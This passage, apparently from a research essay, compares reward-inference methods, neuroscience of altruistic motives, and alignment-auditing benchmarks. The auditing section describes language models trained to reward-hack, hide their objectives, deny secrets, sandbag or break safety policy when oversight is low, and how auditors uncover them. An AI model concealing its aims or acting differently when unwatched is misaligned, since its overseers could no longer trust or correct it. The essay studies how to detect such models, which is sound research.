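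The reassurance from Knox and colleagues also has limits, because a fitted advantage is never exact and small errors can add up around a *loop*, a path that ends where it began. If a loop has a positive total, the agent can gain by going round it forever instead of finishing its task. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing agents that used the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

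Marklund and Van Roy add that advantages depend on the chooser's beliefs about the world. If S's partner stopped bringing food, an agent trained on the fitted advantages would still lose 0.8 by leaving the partner ill. This would be good for the partner, but it would result from an outdated belief about deliveries. An agent trained on an outdated belief that partners are dangerous would harm them.

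### Separating the forecast from the reward

Marklund and Van Roy address this problem by giving the model a second output for the forecast. The designer fits both a reward function and a value function to the choices, using the bootstrapped return instead of the total reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, any pair that reproduces all the choices has a reward function that ranks possible futures correctly, even if the person's forecasts were wrong.

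They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often chose differently. The method still recovered the same reward function from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts had more influence on the choices.

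For S and C, the method needs clips of different lengths. If all the clips last ten steps, S's choices show only that

10 × reward for health + value of health = 2.0

which fits a reward of 0 and a value of 2.0, but also a reward of 0.2 and a value of 0. Clips of twenty steps add a second equation:

20 × reward for health + value of health = 2.0

Now the reward for health has to be 0. For C, the totals are 4.0 and 6.0, which give a reward of 0.2 and a value of 2.0. Unlike the critic's output, these choices let us tell the two agents apart.

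The designer can also compare clips that end in the same state, so the forecasts cancel. In Marklund and Van Roy's experiment, this made learning faster. Suppose two clips both end with a healthy partner and contain no food, but in one the partner is ill for five more steps. S would have no preference, but C would score the healthier clip 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 higher and choose it 73% of the time.

Learning a reward from comparisons between clips suits people better than trained agents. A person can compare two recordings of past events, but an ordinary trained agent only chooses what to do next. An investigator would have to use S's reward to calculate which clip S prefers, but that reward is what they are trying to learn.

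Marklund and Van Roy's basic theorem also requires the chooser to believe that the events in a clip affect the future only temporarily. S and C's world doesn't meet this condition, because changes to the partner's health are permanent. Clips of two lengths are enough for the separation here because health and food are the only things to weigh. In a world with more things to weigh, the designer would need another reason to trust the separation.

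### Can reward-comparison tools remove the error?

Researchers have developed tools to remove misleading differences between reward functions. These tools are useful against shaping, which earlier changed S's critic without changing S's behaviour. Conflation is harder to remove because it usually changes which behaviour is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, measure how far apart two reward functions are with a distance called EPIC. The method first standardises each one:

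standardised reward = reward for this step + γ × average reward from the next state − average reward from this state − γ × overall average

Take the shaping reward that S received earlier, which was 0.2 when the partner stayed healthy, 2.0 when it fell ill, −1.8 when it recovered and 0 when it stayed ill. If the next state is equally likely to be healthy or ill, the average is 1.1 from a healthy state, −0.9 from an ill one and 0.1 overall. For a partner that stays healthy, the standardised reward is

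0.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 − 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

The other three also come to 0, so the shaping disappears. But if the reward model gives 2.0 for reaching a state with a healthy partner, as the model fitted to S's one-step choices did, every average is 1.0. The standardised reward is then 2.0 + 0.9 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 1.0 for a healthy partner and −1.0 for an ill one, so the reward for health remains.

EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two standardised rewards, so their scale does not matter. C's reward for health is perfectly correlated with the one fitted to S's choices. Leaving food aside, EPIC would put the two at a distance of 0, so the model that is wrong about S would match C's true reward. An investigator could find the error by using EPIC to compare the model with S's true reward, but Gleave and colleagues point out that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They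 suggest grouping models from different methods or data, since a large group is more likely to be correct. But if every method leaves out the chooser's forecasts, the models could all share the same mistake.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Two reward functions have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all ways of behaving identically in a given environment. The distance therefore ignores shaping, scale and S′-redistribution, which are the only differences between S and C when C lives in S's world and ignores the food. Even between their true reward functions, the distance would be 0. It would be above 0 in a world where the deliveries had stopped, because their rewards would favour different behaviour there.

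To compare reward functions, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* first standardises them using transitions that may be impossible in the training environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward model's values for unfamiliar transitions can be inaccurate. If an agent always looks after its partner, the training data may include few cases of the partner being ill, so the comparison may depend heavily on the model's guesses about those cases.

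Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to make a single reward function easier to read. Their method searches through shaped versions of the reward for the simplest one, for example one with rewards close to 0 on most steps. In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, they added shaping that made the reward hard to understand, and the method recovered something close to the original. Reward models learned from simulated choices were still noisy after processing, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see.

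In another test, a simulated car had to climb a hill. To imitate people who reward progress, Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward with the optimal value function before generating choices. Their method made the resulting model considerably simpler, but this doesn't show that it can remove conflation. Their shaping added the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which another shaping reward can cancel, whereas conflation adds the value of the state alone.

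Searching for a simple reward can even hide an end. Suppose an investigator applies the search to C's true reward, using only recordings in which the partner's health never changes. With a potential of 2 for a healthy partner and 0 for an ill one, C's reward at each healthy step becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0. Every recorded step then has a reward of 0 for health, so C appears not to care about its partner at all. If the recordings included the partner falling ill and recovering, the same potential would give a reward of −1.8 when the partner fell ill and 1.8 when it recovered, and the investigator could see that health still mattered to C.

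## What do brain studies show about reading altruistic motives from the inside?

Nobody can directly inspect a person's reward function, so psychologists studying why people help have mostly had to change the situation and see whether people still help. Daniel Batson and his colleagues made the best-known attempt in a long series of experiments on empathy.

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that empathy makes people want to benefit the other person as an end. An egoist can reply that watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and that people help to stop feeling bad. Both accounts predict that people who feel empathy will help, but their predictions differ when those people have an easier way to feel better, such as leaving.

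### Helping when it is easy to leave

In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on videotape, but the students believed they were seeing her live. After two of the ten planned rounds, she seemed so distressed that the experimenter asked the student to trade places with her. Half the students knew they could stop watching after the second round, and the other half expected to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her values seem either similar to the student's or different.

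This is how many agreed to trade places:

| | Could stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who had little in common with Elaine helped mostly when they couldn't leave, as people seeking relief would. Most students who had a lot in common with her helped whether or not they could leave. Each figure comes from 11 people, so 91% and 82% differ by one student, and 18% and 64% differ by five.

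The main egoistic reply is that leaving the room doesn't stop anyone from thinking about Elaine. Someone who feels a lot of empathy may expect to keep picturing her, so only helping would bring relief. The same objection came up for artificial agents that could blind themselves to a partner's need. Other psychologists later tested the objection by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of mind. People who felt empathy still helped when they expected to forget the victim easily.

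Cialdini and his colleagues made a different objection in 1997. They argued that people feel empathy for those they see as partly merged with themselves, so helping such a person is a way of helping oneself. The objection applies to the Elaine experiment because making Elaine seem similar to participants could have increased that sense of overlap along with empathy.

As with S, each experiment removes only one way the other person's welfare could affect the helper's own, and a critic can always propose another, such as guilt, pride or the experimenter's good opinion.

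### Two motives behind the same choices

In 2016, researchers at the University of Zurich gave each person one of two motives for being generous, then tried to tell from brain scans which motive the person had.

Each participant sat between two partners who were secretly working for the experimenters. In the empathy group (18 people), the participant repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group (16 people), one partner gave up money in several rounds to spare the participant a shock. Participants in both groups received the same number of shocks themselves. In both groups, the other partner served as a baseline and did nothing that would give the participant a special reason to be kind.

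Participants then lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity, and divided money between themselves and one partner at a time. They could keep the most money for themselves or give up some so that the partner got more. Both groups faced the same choices and were more generous to the special partner than to the baseline one, by about the same amount. In a statistical comparison, an equal increase was about five times as likely as an unequal one.

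The researchers also found no brain region whose activity during generous choices differed between the two groups, even with a very lenient threshold. But the anterior insula, anterior cingulate cortex and ventral striatum were more active when participants were generous to the special partner than to the baseline one. For each participant, the researchers fitted a model of how these three regions raise or lower each other's activity. The model had seven numbers, four for connections between the regions and three for inputs from elsewhere in the brain. They subtracted each person's numbers for the baseline partner from those for the special partner, then trained a classifier on all but one participant and had it guess which group the remaining person came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

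| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change in generosity from baseline | 41% |
| Change in activity in the three regions | 55.2% |
| Change in generosity, plus baseline generosity | 64.2% |
| Change in the seven model numbers | 68.4% |
| Change in the three most informative connections | 77% |
| Change in the seven model numbers, plus their baseline values | 83% |

The first two results are no better than chance and the third is borderline. So the way the regions influenced one another held information that the researchers couldn't find in the regions' activity. The size of the advantage over behaviour is less certain. With 34 people, 68.4% and 64.2% differ by one or two correct guesses. A fairer comparison is between the two classifiers that also had baseline information, which scored 83% and 64.2%. The 77% is probably too high, because the researchers chose those three connections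 by how much they had helped to classify the same people.

The connection from the insula to the striatum best distinguished the groups. It was strongly positive when people returned a kindness and slightly negative when they acted on empathy. The pattern for empathy closely resembled the one for generosity towards the baseline partner, who had given participants no particular reason to be generous.

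Watching a partner in pain increased generosity only in the less generous half of the participants, while receiving a kindness increased it only in the more generous half. Among the less generous participants, empathy also strengthened the connection from the cingulate to the insula, which was already positive in the more generous ones. These comparisons involve groups of only seven to nine people.

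### What did the classifier detect?

The classifier's labels record what happened to each participant before the scan. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and checked that the inductions had worked. In the empathy group, the worse people felt when they saw their partner in pain, the more often they were generous to that partner later (a correlation of −0.51). In the reciprocity group, the better they felt about their partner's help, the more generous they were (0.57).

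This is decent evidence that the inductions affected generosity, but it doesn't show what each person wanted when they gave money. Participants in the reciprocity group also liked their special partner more than the baseline one, and the more they liked that partner, the stronger their connection from insula to striatum. The classifier may therefore have detected liking, and people can like someone without feeling they owe them anything.

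Even if the labels are right, the two motives don't correspond to S and C. *Reciprocity* in this experiment means wanting to return a past kindness, whereas S looks after its partner for future food. A participant who repays a kindness with no thought of further benefit might value either the partner's welfare or repaying debts as an end. A participant who acts on empathy might want the partner to be better off or, as Batson's critics suggest, want relief. The experiment separates two sources of generosity, but either could lead to valuing the partner as an end or as a means.

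### Giving with and without a payoff

*A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give* (Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, 2019) comes closer to the difference between S and C. It combined 36 brain-imaging studies, with 1,150 participants in total, and grouped the decisions by whether the giver could get anything back. In the *altruistic* group, people donated to charity, paid to reduce someone else's pain, or divided money with a person who could not respond. In the *strategic* group, they played games in which generosity might benefit the giver. In the trust game, for example, a player sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, often by three, and the partner decides how much to send back.

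Both kinds of giving activated overlapping parts of the brain's reward network more than selfish choices did. Strategic giving produced more activity in the striatum, while altruistic giving produced more in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area low in the middle of the frontal lobe, and in the rear of the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

These differences could have several causes. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn point out that the satisfaction of an altruistic gift is fairly certain and starts immediately, while the payoff from a strategic one is uncertain and comes later. An altruistic giver may also imagine how the recipient will feel, while a strategic giver has to predict what the recipient will do. The rewards of S and C differ in a similar way, so a scanner that could tell the two apart might only be detecting that S's rewards are irregular and C's are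 steady.

The word "altruistic" is also broader here than in philosophy. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn use it for any generous act with no outside reward, so it covers people who give for a warm glow, to relieve their own distress, or because their parents used to praise them for sharing. An egoist could therefore accept every result in the meta-analysis. People in the strategic group may also have cared about their partners, much like the agent with mixed motives.

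The meta-analysis sorted the decisions by the rules of the games and then looked for differences between brains. It didn't try to read an individual's motive from a scan. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn had full brain maps for 18 of the 35 altruistic studies they identified and for only 10 of the 45 strategic ones, although they could use published coordinates from eight more. One study supplied 164 of the 593 participants in the strategic group.

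### Neurons that respond to another's reward

An fMRI signal averages over very large numbers of neurons, but in monkeys, researchers can record from neurons one at a time. Chang and colleagues recorded from single neurons in three areas at the front of a monkey's brain while it made choices that sent juice to itself, to a second monkey or to neither.

| Area | When most of the neurons responded |
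|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The monkey itself got juice |
| Anterior cingulate sulcus | The other monkey got juice, or neither did |
| Anterior cingulate gyrus | Varied: some for the other monkey's juice, some for the monkey's own, some for both |

A neuron in the sulcus responds just as much when neither monkey gets juice as when only the other monkey does. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* describes these neurons as signalling the juice that the recorded monkey has missed. Without the trials in which neither monkey got juice, the neurons would seem to respond to the other monkey's reward.

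Some neurons in the gyrus pass this check. *The role of the midcingulate cortex in monitoring others' decisions* describes a group that responded when the other monkey got juice but not when the choosing monkey did, although it cautions that their exact location is uncertain. These neurons carry information about what happens to another animal, but it doesn't follow that the monkey wants the other to have juice. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* explains that tracking others' outcomes helps an animal learn by observation and predict what others will do next. An animal that didn't care about its neighbour would still benefit from neurons like these, just as the soup-making agents benefited from tracking how fast their partners worked.

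Neurons that respond to both monkeys' juice are more suggestive, because they might put the other's reward on the same scale as the monkey's own. But they might also only register that some monkey got juice. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports something like this in the amygdala, where neurons tracked the size of a reward in these tasks but not who received it.

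Studies of damage to the anterior cingulate cortex offer stronger evidence, because they can show that the area affects behaviour. In the same kind of task, monkeys with such damage lost some of their tendency to give juice to others. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* leaves the reason open. Giving may have stopped being rewarding, or the monkeys may no longer have connected the pictures on the screen with who would get the juice. Even if giving did stop being rewarding, the monkeys may have valued the other monkey's juice before the damage only as a means to something else, such as a calmer neighbour. To rule this out, experimenters would have to remove whatever the chooser gains from its neighbour's juice, then check whether the chooser's neurons and choices still respond to that juice.

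### From an active region to a motive

Much of the research on human motives relies on *reverse inference*. Researchers see that a brain region is active during a decision, recall that other studies have linked the region to empathy, and conclude that empathy drove the decision. This inference is weaker the more often the region is active for other reasons.

Suppose the insula is active in 80% of the choices that people make out of empathy and 60% of the choices they make for other reasons, and that both kinds of choice are equally common. When the insula is active, the probability of empathy is

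0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

which is barely better than a coin toss. If the insula were active in only 10% of the other choices, the probability would be 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

The insula doesn't seem to be that selective, since it belonged to the Zurich network for both motives. *A neural trait approach to exploring individual differences in social preferences* describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues of people who help a stranger after someone else has helped them. Such helping went with activity in the anterior insula, while helping to gain a good reputation went with activity in the precuneus. To interpret the two kinds of helping, Watanabe and colleagues relied on other studies, which had linked the insula to emotional awareness and empathy, and the precuneus to self-centred thinking.

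Activity in a single brain region can also support opposite conclusions about motive. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* reanalyses data from 31 people who helped someone either out of empathy alone or with a bonus for themselves as well. The temporoparietal junction was more active when there was a bonus. Earlier work had linked this region both to understanding other people's minds and to overcoming selfish impulses, so the paid helpers could have been thinking harder about the other person or struggling with their own selfishness. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* reviews 32 fMRI studies and finds a network spread over much of the brain, with no single region that could serve as a marker of altruism.

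A classifier can avoid part of this problem. The Zurich researchers trained one to find whatever differences separated people given each induction, then measured how often it was right about people who weren't in the training data. This gave them an error rate, and they didn't have to rely on a guess about what the insula does.

But the new participants had gone through the same procedure as the old ones, so a pattern that reflects having recently watched someone in pain would carry over to them just as well as one that reflects wanting to help. A harder test would use people who came to feel empathy in some other way, or who do a different task. *Efficiency Recalibrates Social‐Emotional Trade‐Offs Behind Partner Choice in Direct Reciprocity* applies patterns across studies by measuring how strongly brain maps from earlier work appear in new data on how people repay favours. A strong match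 means that the new activity resembles the old, but whether the motive is also the same depends on how selective the old pattern was for that motive.

Findings about which brain regions are involved have not been very consistent either. Before the meta-analysis, two fMRI studies had compared generosity in a game where the recipient had to accept the money with generosity in a game where the recipient could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn found no overlap between the activations the two studies reported. The reanalysis with the bonus found regional differences between motives where the Zurich experiment had found none, though it compared different motives and used a lenient statistical threshold. None of these studies repeated the Zurich classification on a fresh sample, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes from only 34 people.

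### What a simulation allows

The designer of a simulated agent writes its reward function, so they know what the agent is rewarded for, whereas an experimenter working with people has to induce a motive and hope that it worked. Labels based on the reward function are therefore much better than labels based on who watched whom receive shocks. But they describe only the reward, and an agent can learn to pursue something else, as the agents that collected useless keys did.

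Researchers can also record the activity of every unit in a simulated agent at every step without disturbing the agent. Brain scanners lose signal near the air and bone around the sinuses. This affected the meta-analysis in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the one region that Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn had singled out in advance.

Interventions on human brains are even less precise. Micheli, Negrini and colleagues (2022), in *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, used non-invasive stimulation to test what two prefrontal regions contribute when people punish or reward each other. Such stimulation affects a whole patch of cortex, including neurons unrelated to the motive being studied. Sanyal, by contrast, could switch off the coupling between his agent and its partner without changing anything else. If an experimenter could lesion a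 monkey's brain that precisely, they could remove the value it places on the other animal's juice while leaving its understanding of the pictures intact, which would settle why cingulate damage reduces giving.

Sanyal knew where to cut because he had written the coupling himself. When a network has learned its own connections, the designer first has to find the activity that represents the value of the partner's welfare. A probe may find activity that the agent never uses.

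## Does access to internals beat behavioural testing when the truth is known?

Researchers can measure how much access to a model's internals helps by training the model to have a particular aim, giving it to investigators who don't know the aim, and counting how often they identify the aim with and without that access. The main experiments of this kind have used language models.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. They then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). That is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to tell which tools were responsible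 for the success.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the people with AI agents that could question the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internals. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new game.

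Anthropic found that tools for reading internals and for searching training data were key to winning. But an investigator who could search the records of S's training would see that its reward came only from food, and would not need to examine the critic. To measure what internals add on their own, an experiment has to withhold the training data, as two benchmarks from 2026 do.

### Looking inside or asking better questions

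Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some withhold information from people who might harm animals. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

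The investigator was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows results for chat alone, the three best tools and the worst one.

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Has the model continue plain text, using many prompts | no | 58.0% |
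| Has the model write the user's messages, using many prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Begins the model's answer for it, using many prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Pushes the model's activity towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the varied prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, they did no better than chat, at about 35%. The investigator did not use the plain version of text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The comparison between internal tools and questioning therefore depends a lot on the quality of the questioning.

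The five internal tools helped most with the models that were easiest to investigate, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. For models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

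Extra information can waste the investigator's time. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other cases the investigator had a good clue but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems in this model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same clue, so these results depend on both the tool and its user.

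Access to internals can still help an investigator decide where to look. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of the model, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a network trained to describe another network's activity in words. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two questioning tools.

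*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that questioning worked best. The researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Tools that read the models' internals generally helped a smaller AI model guess the secrets. But beginning the trained model's answer for it, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings.

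Neither benchmark tests whether a model values something as an end or as a means. Using chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. But it did so by noticing that the model protects animals, and an investigator could notice just as easily that both S and C protect their partners.

### When the model's explanations can't be trusted

A model that has learned a secret may reveal it when asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Pando* by deciding in advance how much each model could reveal. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each case lists ten facts, and each rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

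A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to explain them with a false rule based on irrelevant facts, and the rest had no training in explanation. The investigator was again an AI model. It saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and wrote a rule to describe them. A second AI model then used that rule to predict the studied model's decisions in 90 new cases.

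| Evidence | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The best internal tool was *relevance patching*, which works backwards from an answer to estimate how much each fact contributed to it. It was less useful than true explanations but more useful than false explanations or no explanation. Most of the other internal tools did no better than the ten decisions alone.

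Relevance patching found more than the 4.7-point gain without explanations suggests. Predicting a decision often requires knowing an exact threshold, such as a risk of 70, which ten examples may not reveal. When scored on naming the right facts, the investigator improved from 61.6% to 78.4% with the tool.

But some of that advantage did not require access to internals. A simple program that saw only the ten decisions, but knew that every rule was a decision tree, predicted 77.1% of new decisions when there were no explanations and 78.5% when they were false. An investigator who already knows that food and health are the only candidates has a similar head start with S and C.

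Zhong and colleagues also examined why most internal tools failed. They used the models that decided whether to buy a car, and the five facts that had only two possible values. One tool, the *logit lens*, reads a network's middle layers as though they were its output. Which fact was being scored accounted for about 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether that fact affected the decision accounted for only 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Like a probe that finds the partner's health in both S and C, the logit lens mostly found what the network represented, whether or not the decision depended on it.

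They also prove a limit on what internals can add:

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the amount of information the internal evidence gives about the model's decisions, beyond what the investigator can learn from the observed decisions and any explanations. If the critics of S and C give identical outputs in every state the investigator shows them, those outputs contain no information about which agent will abandon its partner. I is then 0, and reading the outputs can't improve the prediction, though other activity in the two networks might still differ.

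### One network with thousands of explanations

Even if an investigator can see every unit and connection in a network, there may be several accounts of what the network is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search almost completely.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. Both methods always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

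Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers even without the rest. They found 85. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its units compute, or about 45,500 in all. They then started with two possible methods and searched for units whose activity matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing this activity altered the output as the method predicted. Both methods passed, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

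The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the size of the networks' hidden layers increased from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the decrease levelled off after about four tasks.

The same thing could happen with S. Suppose one unit in its critic is active whenever its partner is healthy. One investigator labels the unit "my partner is healthy" and another labels it "food will keep coming". The partner's health and continued food always went together in S's training, so both labels fit every recording. Switching the unit off lowers the critic's output by 2.0, which is also consistent with both labels. But if the first label is right, S might value its partner's health as an end, whereas if the second is right, health is a means to food.

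This differs from the problem of many reward functions fitting the same behaviour, because here the investigator can see the whole mechanism and still can't determine what it represents.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with either of two formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation of S is good enough if it predicts what S will do and shows how to change it. Méloux and colleagues describe this position but also consider stricter rules for people who want a single explanation. One rule is to choose the simplest, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one. A more demanding rule is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. They also discuss a proposal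 to test each explanation against several criteria.

They acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that the problem might be smaller in large language models, but point out that someone would have to show this. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

For S, predicting behaviour in new conditions seems the most useful criterion. Suppose the partner stays healthy but can never bring food again. If the unit means "my partner is healthy", it should stay active, and if it means "food will keep coming", it should switch off. But the unit may stay active only because S has never learned what happens when deliveries end, so the investigator also has to predict what S will do after it learns.

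If two explanations made the same predictions about how S would treat its partner in every possible condition, including after further learning, it wouldn't matter to the partner which was right. In practice, an investigator can compare them in only a few conditions, and their predictions may differ in an untested one.

### A matched test for S and C

No published experiment seems to have taken simulated agents that help equally, but for different known reasons, and asked investigators to predict which will keep helping. Work on interpreting groups of learning agents is still scattered, and Poupart and colleagues note that it lacks known correct explanations to check its methods against. S and C could provide some, and the rest of this section proposes how.

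The designer would train many pairs of agents. Both members of a pair would start with the same random network and live in S's world, but C's reward would count the partner's health instead of the food.

If C got 0.2 at each healthy step, an auditor might recognise the effects of its steadier rewards without learning anything about care. It would be better to give C a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 at each healthy step, drawn separately from the deliveries. The average reward is still 0.2, a healthy partner is still worth 2.0 to either agent, and the two agents' rewards are equally irregular.

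Before the audit, the designer offers each agent chances to cure an ill partner, some of which reduce its reward more than others. With accurate values, both agents should stop curing when the reduction reaches 1.8. The designer keeps only the pairs in which both agents stop at about the same point. Auditors then get one of four kinds of evidence:

| Auditor | What they can examine |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The agent's actions in recordings and test runs |
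| Internals only | The critic's outputs and the network's activity, but not the agent's actions |
| Both | All of the above |
| Neither | A description of the experiment |

The first three groups can test the same number of states, including states in which the partner is no use. None of the four groups may see the rewards from training or let the agent learn in a new world. A fifth group could also receive the training records, to measure how much they add.

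Each auditor then records the probability that each agent will still cure an ill partner after the agent has gained power. Once every probability is recorded, the designer lets the agents reach all the food by themselves and continues training them with their original rewards. The simple S stopped curing its partner after 59 updates, but real networks may take much longer, so the designer would need to choose the length of this stage by practising on other agents.

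A fair way to score a prediction is to square its distance from the outcome, counting continued help as 1 and abandonment as 0. An auditor who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. An answer of 0.9 gets 0.01 if the agent goes on helping and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the rule penalises false confidence.

Auditors should also say which reward they think each agent had. An auditor could identify the reward correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the partner, because S might keep helping out of habit and C might have learned to seek a sign of health instead of health itself.

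The result will probably depend on what the critics have experienced. If S's critic has never learned about a useless partner, it may give the same value as C's, and auditors who read only the critic would do no better than chance. Before the audit, the designer could train some critics with useless partners while keeping the actors frozen. This would favour the auditors who see internals, so the designer should report those agents separately. Varying the amount of this training would show how much experience a critic needs before reading it helps auditors predict betrayal.

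### Controls for luck and for accidents of training

Some pairs should contain two agents of the same kind. If every pair contained one S and one C, an auditor who identified one agent would know the other. Such pairs also expose auditors who see a threat in every agent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game with harmless decoys in which investigators classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after they gained more ways to test them. Anthropic likewise included two harmless models alongside three saboteurs in a 2026 blind audit. An auditor who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would pick out all three one time in ten.

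An auditor guessing on 20 independent judgements, each with a 50% chance of being right, would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. So 20 agents might be enough to show that an auditor can do better than chance. They wouldn't be enough to show that access to internals beats behavioural testing by a modest amount, since each correct answer changes the score by 5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues used 240 models for each kind of explanation to measure a gain of 4.7 points. Small simulated agents usually take little compute to train, so hundreds of pairs should be practical.

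Accidents of training are harder to rule out. In an early version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues found that they had trained some models on such narrow data that the secret left unusual traces throughout the models' activity, which made internal tools look unrealistically effective. To prevent this, they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. They also gave the auditor information from the original model, before it had learned any secret, and in most cases this didn't help.

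Similar checks would work for S and C. Some auditors would receive internals from the wrong agent without being told. If they still predicted well, they would have to be using something other than the agent's internals, such as a clue in how the designer presented the agents. Pairs of agents trained with the same reward would show how much two networks can differ because of randomness in training.

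An auditor who practises on agents with known rewards might also learn only to recognise the trace that food rewards leave in a network, much as the Zurich classifier may have detected liking instead of motive. The final test should therefore include agents whose partners are useful in another way, such as by warning them of danger. An auditor who can tell a means from an end should still predict that these agents will abandon their partners once they can see the danger for themselves, but one who has learned only to recognise food rewards will probably mistake these agents for C.
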